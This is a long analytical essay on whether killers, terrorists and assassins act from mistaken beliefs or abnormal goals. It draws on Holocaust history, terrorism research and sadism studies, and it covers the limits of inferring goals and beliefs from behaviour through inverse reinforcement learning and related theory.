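The men's actions and writings are better evidence of their goals. Göring collected titles, palaces and stolen paintings. Albert Speer, the architect who became armaments minister and ran his factories partly on forced labour, wrote in his memoirs that as a young man he would have sold his soul for the chance to design a great building. If so, he would have been just as happy to build for a decent government. But Speer had served twenty years in prison and had a reason to present himself as ambitious, since ambition looks better than a belief in Nazism.

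### Reserve Police Battalion 101

The Nuremberg defendants mostly gave orders. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied people who carried them out. Reserve Police Battalion 101 had about 500 men, many of them middle-aged workers from Hamburg who were too old for the army. On 13 July 1942, in the Polish village of Józefów, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to shoot about 1,500 Jews, mostly women, children and old people. Trapp, close to tears, offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward.

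Once the shooting began, more men dropped out or found ways to avoid it. Browning estimated that at least 80 percent of those who had to shoot carried on until the end. By November 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and forced 45,000 more onto trains to the Treblinka death camp.

Trapp protected the men who refused, and in decades of post-war trials no defence lawyer could document a case in which a German was severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. Fear of punishment therefore does not explain why the men kept shooting. Browning thought they did so mainly out of conformity, deference to authority and concern for their careers, and because propaganda had taught them not to see Jews as people to whom they owed anything. A man who stepped out left his share of the killing to his comrades and risked looking weak. On this account, the men who shot wanted their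 comrades' good opinion about as much as most people do, and gave almost no weight to their victims' lives.

Daniel Goldhagen used many of the same records in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) but concluded that German culture had long contained an "eliminationist" anti-Semitism, and that the men killed because they thought it was right. As evidence he cited the beatings and humiliations that nobody had ordered, the photographs the men took as souvenirs and the number who volunteered for later killings. He also thought Browning had believed too many excuses. Most of the testimony came from interrogations in the 1960s, when a former policeman had a strong reason to tell prosecutors he had been reluctant.

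Browning replied that a historian who throws out every statement that favours the speaker will be left only with evidence of willing killers. He added that the battalion included a few men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in Germany, and that no witness recalled them behaving differently. This is weak evidence, since the witnesses may not have mentioned a difference. A more serious objection to Goldhagen is that Ukrainian, Lithuanian and Romanian units also murdered Jews in large numbers, so a specifically German culture cannot have been necessary for such killing.

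The disagreement between Browning and Goldhagen matters less to the argument about insanity than it did to historians. Browning thought the policemen mostly had ordinary goals, while Goldhagen thought they were badly mistaken in regarding Jewish villagers as a deadly enemy, and that hatred also shaped what they wanted. Neither historian thought that several hundred policemen from Hamburg had started out with a final goal that would have made them kill under any government.

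### Mental illness among terrorists

A policeman under orders may go along with things he would never have thought of doing himself. Terrorists usually volunteer, which makes it more tempting to think they were abnormal to begin with. In *Are Terrorists Mentally Deranged?*, Ruby (2002) reviewed theories of terrorism and sorted them into two groups. Some psychologists traced terrorism to a damaged personality. Strentz, for example, matched each role in the Symbionese Liberation Army, an American gang of the 1970s, with a type of disorder. Others thought people learn terrorism as they learn anything else, because it brings rewards, including pride in serving a cause.

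Ruby found no sound evidence that mental illness was more common among terrorists than among other people. Studies of terrorists' unhappy childhoods had no control groups, and most people have had trouble with their parents. He added that being a terrorist could cause mental illness. Someone who spends years hiding from the police becomes suspicious and rigid, and an examiner might then call him paranoid.

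He went further and described terrorists as "rational, lucid people who have valid motives". The lack of evidence for mental illness doesn't support that whole description. A person without a mental disorder may still believe absurd things about his enemies, and whether his motives are valid is a moral question.

*A False Dichotomy?* (Corner and Gill, 2015) later provided better data by comparing 119 terrorists who had acted alone or in isolated pairs with 119 members of terrorist groups. The odds of mental illness were 13.49 times as high among the lone actors. That figure corresponds to 38 ill lone actors (32%) and 4 ill group members (3.4%), because (38/81) ÷ (4/115) = 13.49. A lone actor was therefore about nine times as likely to be ill, but most lone actors had no known illness.

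Groups may produce this difference by turning away recruits who seem unreliable, as the SSRC essay on the psychology of terrorism would lead one to expect. If so, the low rate among members reflects whom recruiters accept and is weak evidence about who wants to join.

Corner, Gill and Mason later studied 153 terrorists who had acted alone or in pairs. More than 40 percent had a psychiatric diagnosis, but only about 12 percent had schizophrenia or another disorder in which delusions are typical. The rate of schizophrenia was 8.5 percent, far above the roughly 1 percent in the general population. So delusions may well explain some lone attacks, but they could not explain most of those in this sample.

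The largest review so far is by Sarma, Carthy and Cox (2022), in *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*. They collected 73 samples with 13,648 terrorists and pooled the rates where they could:

| What Sarma and colleagues pooled | Rate over a lifetime |
|---|---|
| Diagnosed disorder, all terrorists | 17.4% |
| Any mental health difficulty, all terrorists | 25.5% |
| Any difficulty, lone actors | 36.1% |
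| Any difficulty, other terrorists | 20.5% |
| Any difficulty that began before the terrorism or its detection | 27.8% |

For comparison, they cite surveys in which about 29 percent of people worldwide had a mental disorder at some time in their lives. They conclude that the evidence does not show unusually high rates among terrorists in general. The averages combine samples with very different rates of diagnosed disorder, such as 0.5 percent in one and 42.4 percent in another. Two other reviews, summarised in *Psychopathology in female offenders of terrorism and violent extremism* (2023), found ranges of 0 to 57 percent and 3.4 to 48.5 percent.

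Comparing terrorists with other violent people can be more informative. In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychiatrists Lyons and Harbinson examined people in Northern Ireland who had been involved in killings. They judged 16 percent of the 47 political killers mentally ill, compared with 58 percent of the 59 others. However, defence lawyers had requested the examinations, perhaps for different reasons in political cases. Sarma and colleagues were able to make similar comparisons using nine studies, in which the odds of mental illness among terrorists ranged from about two-thirds to about three times the odds in the comparison group.

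Newer work has not changed the overall picture, but *Youth mental health and religiously framed radicalization* (2026) points out that most of the evidence comes from Western countries. One of the few exceptions is a study of young people in Iraqi Kurdistan imprisoned for offences linked to the Islamic State. It found that 89.8 percent had depression and 69.5 percent had post-traumatic stress disorder, though war and prison could easily have caused both.

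### How well ill attackers plan

People with a mental illness can still plan attacks, so a well-planned attack is not good evidence that the attacker was mentally healthy. Corner and Gill found that lone actors with a mental illness were at least as likely as those without one to stockpile weapons, train, choose their victims selectively and carry the attack through. The first finding in a later summary of this research, Gill (2024) in *Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet*, is that rational planning is "just as likely" among those with a mental illness.

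The samples were biased because they included only people whom a court had convicted or who had died in the attempt. Someone too confused to buy a weapon or find the target would rarely be included. The finding therefore shows that, among people who get as far as a serious plot, the quality of the plan is a poor guide to whether they are ill. It does not show that illness has no effect on planning.

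Lone attackers fail more often than groups. According to Police Professional's *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study*, 30 percent of lone attackers completed their plan, compared with 41 percent of those in groups. But lone attackers have nobody to keep watch or fix a detonator, and they were also more likely to reveal their intentions online. These disadvantages could explain the difference even if none of them were mentally ill.

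### What public records can establish

Many studies of terrorists rely on newspapers and court reports. These sources can show fairly reliably that a man rented a van, and sometimes that a doctor diagnosed him with schizophrenia before the attack. They are much less useful for showing that he was well, because reporters may not look for an illness or the family may hide it. Sarma and colleagues found a rate of 39.1 percent in samples that drew on interviews or confidential files, and 21.2 percent in samples from public sources. They assessed 51 papers for risk of bias and rated 50 of them as high.

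The comparison with the general population is unreliable. The worldwide figure of 29 percent comes from surveys that interviewed every participant, while the 17.4 percent figure for terrorists comes from sources that may have missed diagnoses. If they missed half, the true rate would be about 35 percent, and terrorists would seem less healthy than average. The older view that terrorists are mentally healthier than other people has been largely debunked, according to *Radicalisation in adolescents* (2024). Missing records are less likely to explain the gap between lone and group actors. For the true rates in Corner and Gill's samples to be equal, the sources would have had to miss about nine out of ten ill group members and no ill lone actors.

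Records can also make people seem more ill than they are. After Edward Archer shot a Philadelphia police officer in January 2016 and said that he had done it for Islam, his mother told reporters that he had been hearing voices. She may have been right, but she also had an obvious reason to want an explanation that made him less guilty. Sarma and colleagues insist that only a professional assessment can establish a mental disorder, and many attackers die before anyone can assess them.

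*Beyond binary* used confidential files to study 404 people referred to the authorities over terrorism. About 70 percent had a diagnosis that officials considered relevant to the risk, and the rate was much the same whether or not they had been violent (p = 0.579). That is some evidence that illness did not turn extremists into attackers. However, the 70 percent depends on who gets referred, so it can't be used as an estimate for terrorists in general.

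Even when a diagnosis is certain, it does not show what the person wanted. An attacker with depression might want to die, and one with schizophrenia might act on political views that he would have held anyway. *Psychopathology in Dutch women with terrorist behaviours* notes that where a disorder matters at all, it is often part of the context rather than the cause. To tell which explanation is right, an investigator needs to know what the attacker believed and hoped for, but few datasets record that in detail.

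### Assassins and would-be assassins

The U.S. Secret Service, which protects the president, tried to answer this question. In the 1980s it came across four people who had been stalking presidents but did not match the standard profile of an assassin. Fein and Vossekuil (1999), in *Assassination in the United States*, then studied all 83 people known to have attacked a prominent public figure in the country since 1949, or approached one with a weapon.

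Mental illness was common among them. According to figures cited by Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, a police and health unit, 61 percent had a history of psychiatric problems, 43 percent had had delusional ideas and 10 percent had heard voices ordering them to be violent. The centre's paper also quotes Park Dietz, the psychiatrist from the Yates trial, and his colleague Martell, who wrote that mentally disordered people carried out every well-documented attack on an American public figure.

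Yet these people planned their attacks, usually for weeks or months, Fein told CBS News. They often considered several targets before choosing one, according to the U.S. Secret Service, and hardly ever warned the target. Reason's *Just Your Typical Would-Be Assassin* reports that, of those who went to trial, only John Hinckley was acquitted on grounds of insanity. Some others ended up in psychiatric hospitals, including two of the four stalkers, according to KUNC's *Fame Through Assassination* (2011).

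Fein and Vossekuil rejected the usual division of assassins into the political and the deranged. Among those who acted alone, they thought only Sirhan Sirhan, who killed Robert F. Kennedy, might have had a mainly political motive, and they suspected that even he mostly wanted fame. According to their list of motives, which the political science blog Good Authority reproduces, attackers wanted fame, revenge, money, political change, attention for some problem, a special relationship with the target, an end to their own pain, or the chance to save the country or the world. Only revenge makes the victim's suffering or death the point of the attack, and the wish for revenge is not rare.

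Some assassins and would-be assassins considered several targets, which suggests that the killing was a means to a more ordinary goal. Arthur Bremer spent weeks in 1972 trying to get close enough to shoot President Nixon, then gave up and shot George Wallace, the governor of Alabama. In his diary he worried that people abroad had never heard of Wallace and that the shooting would get little coverage. Killing Wallace was evidently a means of getting attention. John Hinckley followed President Carter before he shot President Reagan, and he hoped to impress the actress Jodie Foster. Wanting a woman's love is an ordinary goal, but his idea of how to win it was wildly mistaken.

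Motives may have changed since then. Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015* describes a study in which an FBI agent and a colleague examined 58 people who attacked public figures in that period. They found only one who wanted fame, whereas fame was a motive in 38 percent of the incidents in the Secret Service study. Part of the difference may lie in the methods, because the later study relied on public information, while Fein and Vossekuil also interviewed some of the attackers, and a wish for fame is easier to discover by asking.

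### Whether terrorists want what they say they want

Terrorist groups, unlike most lone assassins, publish their aims. The political scientist Martha Crenshaw took these aims seriously and argued that terrorism can be a strategic choice. A group that is too weak for open war and has failed to win mass support may judge that bombs are a cheap way to get noticed and frighten its enemy. Ruby reviews work in which Crenshaw describes terrorists as having learned to believe that violence is feasible, effective and morally justified.

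One strategic aim is to provoke the enemy into overreacting. The SSRC essay gives an example from 1986, when the United States bombed Libya in response to terrorism and hit an apartment building, killing women and children. Groups hostile to America gained sympathy across North Africa. An attack that looks pointless or self-defeating can serve a plan if the planners foresee the reaction.

Max Abrahms doubted that terrorism achieves much. In 2006 he examined 28 groups on the U.S. State Department's list of terrorist organisations. By his count, they had achieved 3 of their 42 policy objectives, or 7 percent. Groups that mainly attacked civilians did worst. In a 2008 paper, "What Terrorists Really Want", he added that terrorist groups often reject compromises that would give them much of what they demand, change their demands, leave attacks unclaimed and fight rivals who share their cause.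 The Tamil Tigers, for example, killed many members of other Tamil groups.

Abrahms concluded that many people join terrorist groups for company. Recruits are often lonely or uprooted, they tend to follow friends or relatives into the group, and some know little about its ideology. If they want to belong, it makes sense for them to keep the group alive whether or not it wins. Ruby's review includes Strentz's similar, older claim that a terrorist acts more from psychological and social needs than from a wish to improve society.

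The low success rate is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Weak groups tend to fail whatever they do, so we should compare their results with what they could expect from the alternatives. Suppose a group values independence at 100, gives a bombing campaign a 7 percent chance of achieving it, and expects to lose 5 by carrying it out. The campaign's expected utility is 0.07 × 100 − 5 = 2. If the group would lose nothing by protesting peacefully but would have only a 1 percent chance of success, protest has an expected utility of 1, and the group will choose the bombing campaign. Abrahms's sample also over-represented failures, because a group that had achieved its aims and disbanded before 2001 would not have been on the list.

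A group may also overestimate its chance of success. Algeria's independence in 1962, after a long campaign that included bombings of civilians, encouraged other movements to expect the same result, while the many failed campaigns attracted less attention. Members of a group that makes this mistake would want what they say they want but be wrong about how to get it. The rejected compromises and the killing of allies are harder to explain as the result of this mistake, so they are better evidence that something besides the official aims motivates the group.

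Leaders and followers may also want different things. A commander can use bombings to pursue independence while the young men who plant them take part mainly to be with their friends.

A story about Black September, the Palestinian group that killed eleven Israeli athletes and coaches at the Munich Olympics in 1972, comes close to a direct test of whether such people have abnormal goals. In 2001 the terrorism researcher Bruce Hoffman reported a Palestinian general's account of how the leadership shut the group down. It introduced the men to young women and offered money, a flat and a job to those who married, with a bonus for having a baby. According to the general, the married men gave up terrorism and would not even risk travelling abroad on legitimate business. Nobody seems to have confirmed his account. If it is true, the prospect of a comfortable family life was enough to make these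 men give up terrorism.

### The myth of pure evil

Some writers think that people often overestimate how strange their enemies' motives are. In *Evil* (1997), the psychologist Roy Baumeister described a "myth of pure evil", common in films, propaganda and victims' accounts. In the myth, the evildoer harms innocent people because he enjoys it, comes from outside the community and has always been evil. Baumeister thought that most real violence comes from greed or ambition, wounded pride, or ideals that seem to justify it, and that enjoyment of cruelty accounts for only a small part.

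Baumeister had evidence that victims and perpetrators describe the same kind of event differently. In a 1990 study, he, Stillwell and Wotman asked people to write one true story about making someone angry and another about someone making them angry. As victims, people tended to call the other person's behaviour senseless or malicious and to describe lasting harm. As perpetrators, they usually gave a reason for what they had done and treated the matter as closed. The same people wrote both kinds of story, so the difference could not be due to their characters.

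These were mostly everyday quarrels, which are very different from mass murder. The comparison also gives no reason to trust the perpetrators' accounts. In a follow-up experiment, Stillwell and Baumeister had people retell the same story as either the perpetrator or the victim, and both groups distorted it about equally.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, made a similar argument in "Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?" (2007). He started from correspondence bias, the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. In a 1967 experiment, Jones and Harris showed students essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when the students knew that the writer had not chosen which side to argue, they rated the writer of a pro-Castro essay at 44 on a 10-to-70 scale of support for Castro, and the writer of an anti-Castro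 essay at 23.

Yudkowsky argued that someone who sees an atrocity mistakenly infers that the person who committed it has a uniquely evil character. He wrote that hardly anyone thinks of himself as the villain, and that the hijackers of September 11, 2001, saw themselves as heroes. An accurate account of an enemy's motives, he argued, will seldom make the enemy look evil in his own eyes. He did not excuse the hijackers or deny that people may have to fight such enemies.

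The general bias may be smaller than Yudkowsky supposed. Malle pooled 173 studies in 2006 and found almost no overall difference between how people explain their own behaviour and how they explain other people's. But the expected difference did appear for bad events, which are the ones that matter here.

Madness may appeal as an explanation for a similar reason. Silke, who first wrote about this explanation in 1998, remarked in 2024 that it had persisted despite decades of research. Silke thinks its simplicity can hide causes that are less convenient to admit.

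Baumeister and Yudkowsky both give reasons to distrust a first impression that someone's motives are monstrous, but they don't show that the impression is always wrong. A man can see himself as a hero and still have a final goal that most people abhor, for example if he thinks making unbelievers suffer is glorious in itself.

### Sadism

Sadists are the clearest candidates for an abnormal final goal, because they enjoy other people's suffering. They must also have part of their world model right, since they could not enjoy a victim's pain without knowing about it. This distinguishes them from people who hurt others because they don't notice or don't care.

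Baumeister guessed that about one perpetrator in twenty enjoys inflicting harm. Milder forms of this enjoyment are more widespread. In 2013 Buckels, Jones and Paulhus offered about 70 students a choice of unpleasant jobs: killing woodlice in a coffee grinder, helping someone else kill them, cleaning toilets or putting a hand in ice water. A little over a quarter chose to kill the woodlice themselves, though a hidden barrier kept the animals safe. These students scored higher than the others on a sadism questionnaire, and the higher they scored, the more they said they had enjoyed the task.

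Killing woodlice might just seem less unpleasant than cleaning toilets, so the team's other experiment is more useful. Students could blast an opponent with loud noise, and the opponent never retaliated. When they had to earn the chance by doing a boring task, only the students with high sadism scores increased their efforts to hurt him. They gained nothing else from it, so they seem to have wanted the harm for its own sake. But they were ordinary students who had presumably never tortured anyone. A dangerous sadist may differ from them in how strongly he wants to cause pain and how little he cares about anything else.

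Researchers have studied sexual sadists more than other sadists. DSM-5 estimates that fewer than 10 percent of the sex offenders whom American states detain after their sentences have sexual sadism disorder, compared with 37 to 75 percent of people who have committed sexually motivated murders. Such murders make up only about 1 percent of American homicides, so on these figures sexual sadists commit fewer than one murder in a hundred. But the diagnosis is not very reliable. When Marshall and colleagues gave the same 12 case descriptions to 15 forensic psychiatrists in 2002, the psychiatrists' agreement was only 0.14, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

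Some of these men plan extremely well. In 1990 Dietz, Hazelwood and Warren described 30 sexually sadistic criminals, most of them murderers, and found that 28 had planned their crimes carefully. Many had chosen a place in advance and kept their victims captive there for a day or more. The researchers drew the cases from FBI files, which over-represent extreme and well-documented crimes, so ordinary sadistic offenders may be less organised. But the 28 men closely fit the description in the argument about insanity: they understood the world well enough to carry out long and difficult crimes, and their desires set them apart from other people.

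A sadist's pleasure in his victim's pain does not show that the pain is only a means to pleasure. If it did, stamp collectors would want pleasure and not stamps, and nobody would have any final goal except pleasure. A better test is whether the sadist would accept a substitute. If he would lose interest in victims once a drug gave him the same excitement, their pain was an instrumental goal. If he would refuse the drug because he wanted a real person to suffer, the suffering was a final goal. Many offenders spend years on fantasies before they attack anyone, and some say that fantasy stopped being enough, which suggests that no substitute would satisfy them.

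A taste for cruelty can also develop after the first killing. Many of the policemen at Józefów were sick or wept during the shootings, and that evening they drank heavily and would not talk about it. Browning found that within months some of them were joking about the shootings and volunteering for more. These men may have ended up with an abnormal goal, but that goal cannot explain why they began killing.

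## Whether behaviour can tell false beliefs from abnormal goals

Nobody can observe a killer's goals directly, so historians, psychiatrists and jurors infer them from what he did and said. They usually infer his beliefs from the same evidence. In the argument about insanity, the evidence for both is a single plot.

### Working out one part from the other two

Given any two of an agent's world model, goal and policy, one can try to work out the third, with suitable assumptions. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, as when a chess program uses the rules and the aim of winning to choose its moves. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to recover the goal from a world model and a policy. For example, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips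 to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The theorem by Richens and colleagues covers the remaining case, using a known goal and the agent's policy, as shown by its bets, to recover its world model.

Economists have also inferred professional tennis players' beliefs from their known goals. A server presumably wants to win the game, so where he serves indicates how he thinks each direction affects his chances.

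An observer who knows only an agent's policy has far too little information to identify the goals and beliefs behind it. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a policy that may randomise consists of 80 independent probabilities, four for each state. Rawat and Rust count 2,081 numbers in the goals and beliefs: 80 for the rewards, 2,000 for the transition probabilities and one for how much the agent discounts the future. Many different combinations of goals and beliefs therefore produce the same policy.

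To infer goals from behaviour, economists often assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. If people's beliefs are accurate in this sense and they plan well, strange behaviour can only come from strange goals. Those who attribute behaviour to abnormal goals reason in the same way, except that they cite the plan's success as evidence that the person's beliefs were true. That success is evidence only for the beliefs on which the plan depended.

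### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann write p(R) = π for a planner p that turns a reward function R into a policy π. They proved that any reward function is compatible with any policy.

1. Take any R and any π, and let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.
2. Then p(R) = π.

They call the proof trivial, and a planner that ignores goals is hardly a planner at all. But their second construction uses planners that do respond to goals. For every planner p there is an opposite planner, −p, which treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. It follows that

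(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose that a nurse named Clara can give a patient either medicine or poison, and gives him poison. At least three descriptions fit:

| Description of Clara | Value of harming | Value of helping | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and cruel | 1 | −1 | Takes the option she values most | Harms |
| Perverse and kind | −1 | 1 | Takes the option she values least | Harms |
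| Without goals | 0 | 0 | Harms whatever she values | Harms |

Watching Clara for longer would not help. If she locks the door so that nobody will interrupt her, this is a sensible precaution under the first description and another perverse mistake under the second. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and even then the observer cannot tell which description is right. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help Clara get what she wants, because they should hand her the poison if she is cruel and hide it if she is kind.

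The result also raises a problem for premise 3, that the actor plans competently. We have to decide what Clara wants before we can call her competent, because if she is kind, her behaviour makes her the worst possible planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs as part of the planner, so their theorem covers descriptions that a jury should take seriously, and not only the perverse Clara. Clara may want the patient dead, or she may want to save him from hell and believe, as Andrea Yates did about her children, that only death can do it. Anna and Boris, the two arsonists, differ in the same way.

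### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence, so one might look for the simplest combination of planner and goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Turning the cruel Clara into the kind one requires only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the goal, so the shortest programs for the two Claras are almost equally long.

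The simplest descriptions are worse than either of these. Any combination of planner and goal has to generate the policy, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. An observer can get very close to that limit by saying that Clara has no goals and just does what she does, or that her only wish in each situation is to do exactly what she does.

A realistic description of a person is much longer, because it has to include the size of all her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of these people would also have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the realistic description is much longer, and do not claim to have proved it. Their result also depends on using a reasonable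 programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right description of Clara is a single symbol.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare the problem to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions. Davidson's principle of charity is one example.

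In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob. Only four tens would beat her hand, and Bob is very unlikely to have them, but he has been playing as if his cards were excellent. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, from the odds, that Bob has the weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the four tens. Each goal explains her call only when combined with a different belief about Bob's cards.

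In practice, one could see what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. When Bob shows her a weak hand, she will call if she wants money and fold if she wants him to win. But this test also relies on a normative assumption, because a perverse Alice would do the opposite in both cases.

### When utility depends on the state of the world

A similar problem arises even for agents who plan perfectly. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms, an observer can separate her probabilities from her utilities. This works only if a given prize is worth the same to her in every state of the world.

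Robert Aumann challenged this condition in a 1971 letter to Savage. He imagined a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation and who can bet $100 either on her survival or on a coin toss. Suppose the man thinks she has an even chance of surviving, and that the money would be worth 10 to him if she lived but only 2 if she died. Betting on her survival has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, while betting on the coin has 0.5 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 3, so he bets on her survival.

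He would value the bet on her survival the same as an unrelated lottery with a 5/6 chance of paying out. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to him whether or not she survived would conclude that he gave her a 5/6 chance of surviving. Savage replied that the difficulty was serious but that he would live with it until someone found a better theory.

Choices depend on probability multiplied by utility, so different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same behaviour. A man who spends everything he has on preparing for an invasion may give it a probability of 0.9 and value being ready at 10, or give it a probability of 0.01 and value being ready at 900. The product is 9 in both cases, but in the first he may have a false belief, while in the second his belief is fairly sensible and he gives an ordinary wish for security extraordinary weight.

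Betting is a poor way to find out whether someone has false beliefs or abnormal goals. Someone who expects the world to end in June may refuse to bet on it, because he could not spend his winnings.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

People nevertheless infer what others believe and want all the time. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed that observers imagine how a roughly rational person would act on various goals, then use Bayes' rule to work backwards from the action to the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, extended the method to infer beliefs and desires together.

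In their experiment, fewer than 20 participants watched short animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes park on his campus, but it has only two parking spots, and a building hides one of them from him. In one animation, the student passes the Korean truck, walks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and had hoped to find it round the corner, although no Mexican truck appears.

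In a simplified calculation, an observer initially thinks each cuisine is equally likely to be the student's favourite, and that the student is equally likely to expect a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or nothing in the hidden spot. The observer also assumes that the student makes the sensible move nine times out of ten. If the student likes Mexican food best and expects to find it, he walks on with a probability of 0.9. He then has to choose between his two less favoured trucks, and picks the Korean one with a probability of 0.5, so the whole walk has a probability of 0.45. If he likes Lebanese food best and expects to find it, the walk has a probability of only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, because turning back would be a mistake. After the observer has done this for all nine combinations of favourite and expectation, the probability that Mexican food is the favourite rises from 33 to 59 percent,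 as does the probability that the student expected a Mexican truck.

Baker and colleagues compared participants' ratings of the student's desires and beliefs with their model's predictions. The correlation was 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. For a rival model, in which the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.11. So the participants did not simply assume that the student was right about the world and infer his desires from his route. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) later added inferences about what a person can see.

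The student was a cartoon with no real beliefs or desires, so these figures measure how well the model matches the participants, not how accurately people infer what others think and want. The model also had only a few possible beliefs and desires to choose from, a limitation that *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* points out, whereas a killer might want or believe almost anything.

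The method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by assuming that people are approximately rational, which *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* calls the principle of rational action. An observer who thought the student was as likely to seek out food he disliked as food he liked could not tell whether Mexican food was his favourite or his least favourite. The assumption is harmless when explaining a choice of lunch, but in a dispute about sanity it comes close to assuming the answer, because it treats faulty planning as very unlikely from the start.

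The conclusions also depend on what the observer already believed. *What people learn from punishment* describes experiments in which people saw how an authority responded to an act, then judged how wrong the act was and what had motivated the authority. Their judgements varied with their earlier beliefs about both, and an inverse-planning model reproduced the variation. Two jurors can therefore reason equally well from the same plot and still disagree about the plotter's motives.

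### How much more evidence narrows the possibilities

A goal is partially identifiable if the evidence rules out some candidates but leaves several. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the remaining candidates the feasible set. Each piece of evidence is compatible with a set of goals, and the feasible set contains only the goals that belong to all of these sets.

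Watching an agent in a single environment often can't rule out the wrong goals. Suppose one man values burning a building at 90 and sees petrol only as a means. Another values buying petrol at 50 and using it on the building at 40. Both get 90 from buying the petrol and lighting the fire, so both do it. If someone demolishes the building beforehand, only the second man still buys petrol. Rawat and Rust give a general formula for such pairs of reward functions, which lead to the same behaviour until the environment changes. They also cite a proof that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can identify its rewards up to a constant, but the observer has to know what the agent believes about each environment.

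Observing someone in different groups can also help show what he wants. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers agents that care about one another's rewards as well as their own. An observer who sees them in only one group cannot determine what each wants for itself, even knowing how altruistic each one is. Similarly, if a bomber moved to a cell of strangers, an observer could learn more about whether the bomber acts for the cause or for his friends.

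*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests starting with tasks where the goal is already clear. A driver presumably wants to avoid hitting things, so his mistakes reveal how he plans, and an observer can use that knowledge to interpret his behaviour when his goal is unclear. This might expose a general fault in someone's planning, but not a single delusion that affects none of those tasks. *More Than Irrational* (2025) also infers how a poor memory distorts a person's choices, but it assumes that the person knows how the environment works, which a deluded person may not.

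Even when an AI's goal is known, its behaviour may not reveal its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the results of both. Doctors then consider using it for patients on a second drug that has changed their blood pressure. Two world models fit everything the AI has done so far but favour different treatments for these patients. Observing the AI in more environments narrows the possibilities. But if the AI learns only that something has changed, and not how, its past behaviour does not rule out any choice.

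Bellot and colleagues also show that behaviour only partly reveals how much harm an agent thinks it does. Suppose two drugs each have a 50% recovery rate. A doctor who always prescribes the first may think that the same patients would recover on the second, so his choice harms nobody. Or he may think that everyone who fails to recover on the first would have recovered on the second, so his choice harms half his patients. His prescriptions and their results are the same in both cases.

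People often have to act before they can settle such questions. Lazzati and Metelli recommend choosing the action whose worst result across the feasible set of goals is least bad. Suppose the owner of a building does not know whether an arsonist fears the building or loves fires. Showing the arsonist that the building is harmless costs nothing and stops him if he fears it, but leads to a loss of 100 if he loves fires. Hiring a guard costs 10 and works in either case, so the owner should hire the guard. If even the best choice could lead to a disaster, the owner has to look for more evidence or accept the risk.

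### Correcting the facts

The most direct way to tell a false belief from an abnormal goal is to correct the belief and see what the person does. On 4 December 2016, Edgar Maddison Welch drove from North Carolina to a pizzeria in Washington with a rifle. He had read online that people were holding children there as sex slaves. He searched the building, shot at a locked door and found no children. Then he put down his guns and surrendered to the police without having hurt anyone.

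An abnormal goal explains Welch's behaviour badly, because if he had wanted to shoot people, there were many he could have shot. He wanted to rescue children, and he stopped when he saw that there were none to rescue. Losing the belief that children were there was enough to remove his reason for being there, though his other beliefs changed little. He told *The New York Times* afterwards that his information "wasn't 100 percent", but he would not dismiss the wider story.

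The test is much less informative when the person carries on. The table uses invented figures for someone who sees good evidence that his reason for an attack is false, and it treats three explanations as equally likely beforehand.

| Explanation | Chance that he stops | Probability if he stops | Probability if he carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake | 80% | 84% | 10% |
| Delusion | 10% | 11% | 44% |
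| Abnormal goal | 5% | 5% | 46% |

If he stops, he almost certainly had a false belief. If he carries on, he probably didn't make an ordinary mistake, but the test does little to show whether he has a delusion or an abnormal goal.

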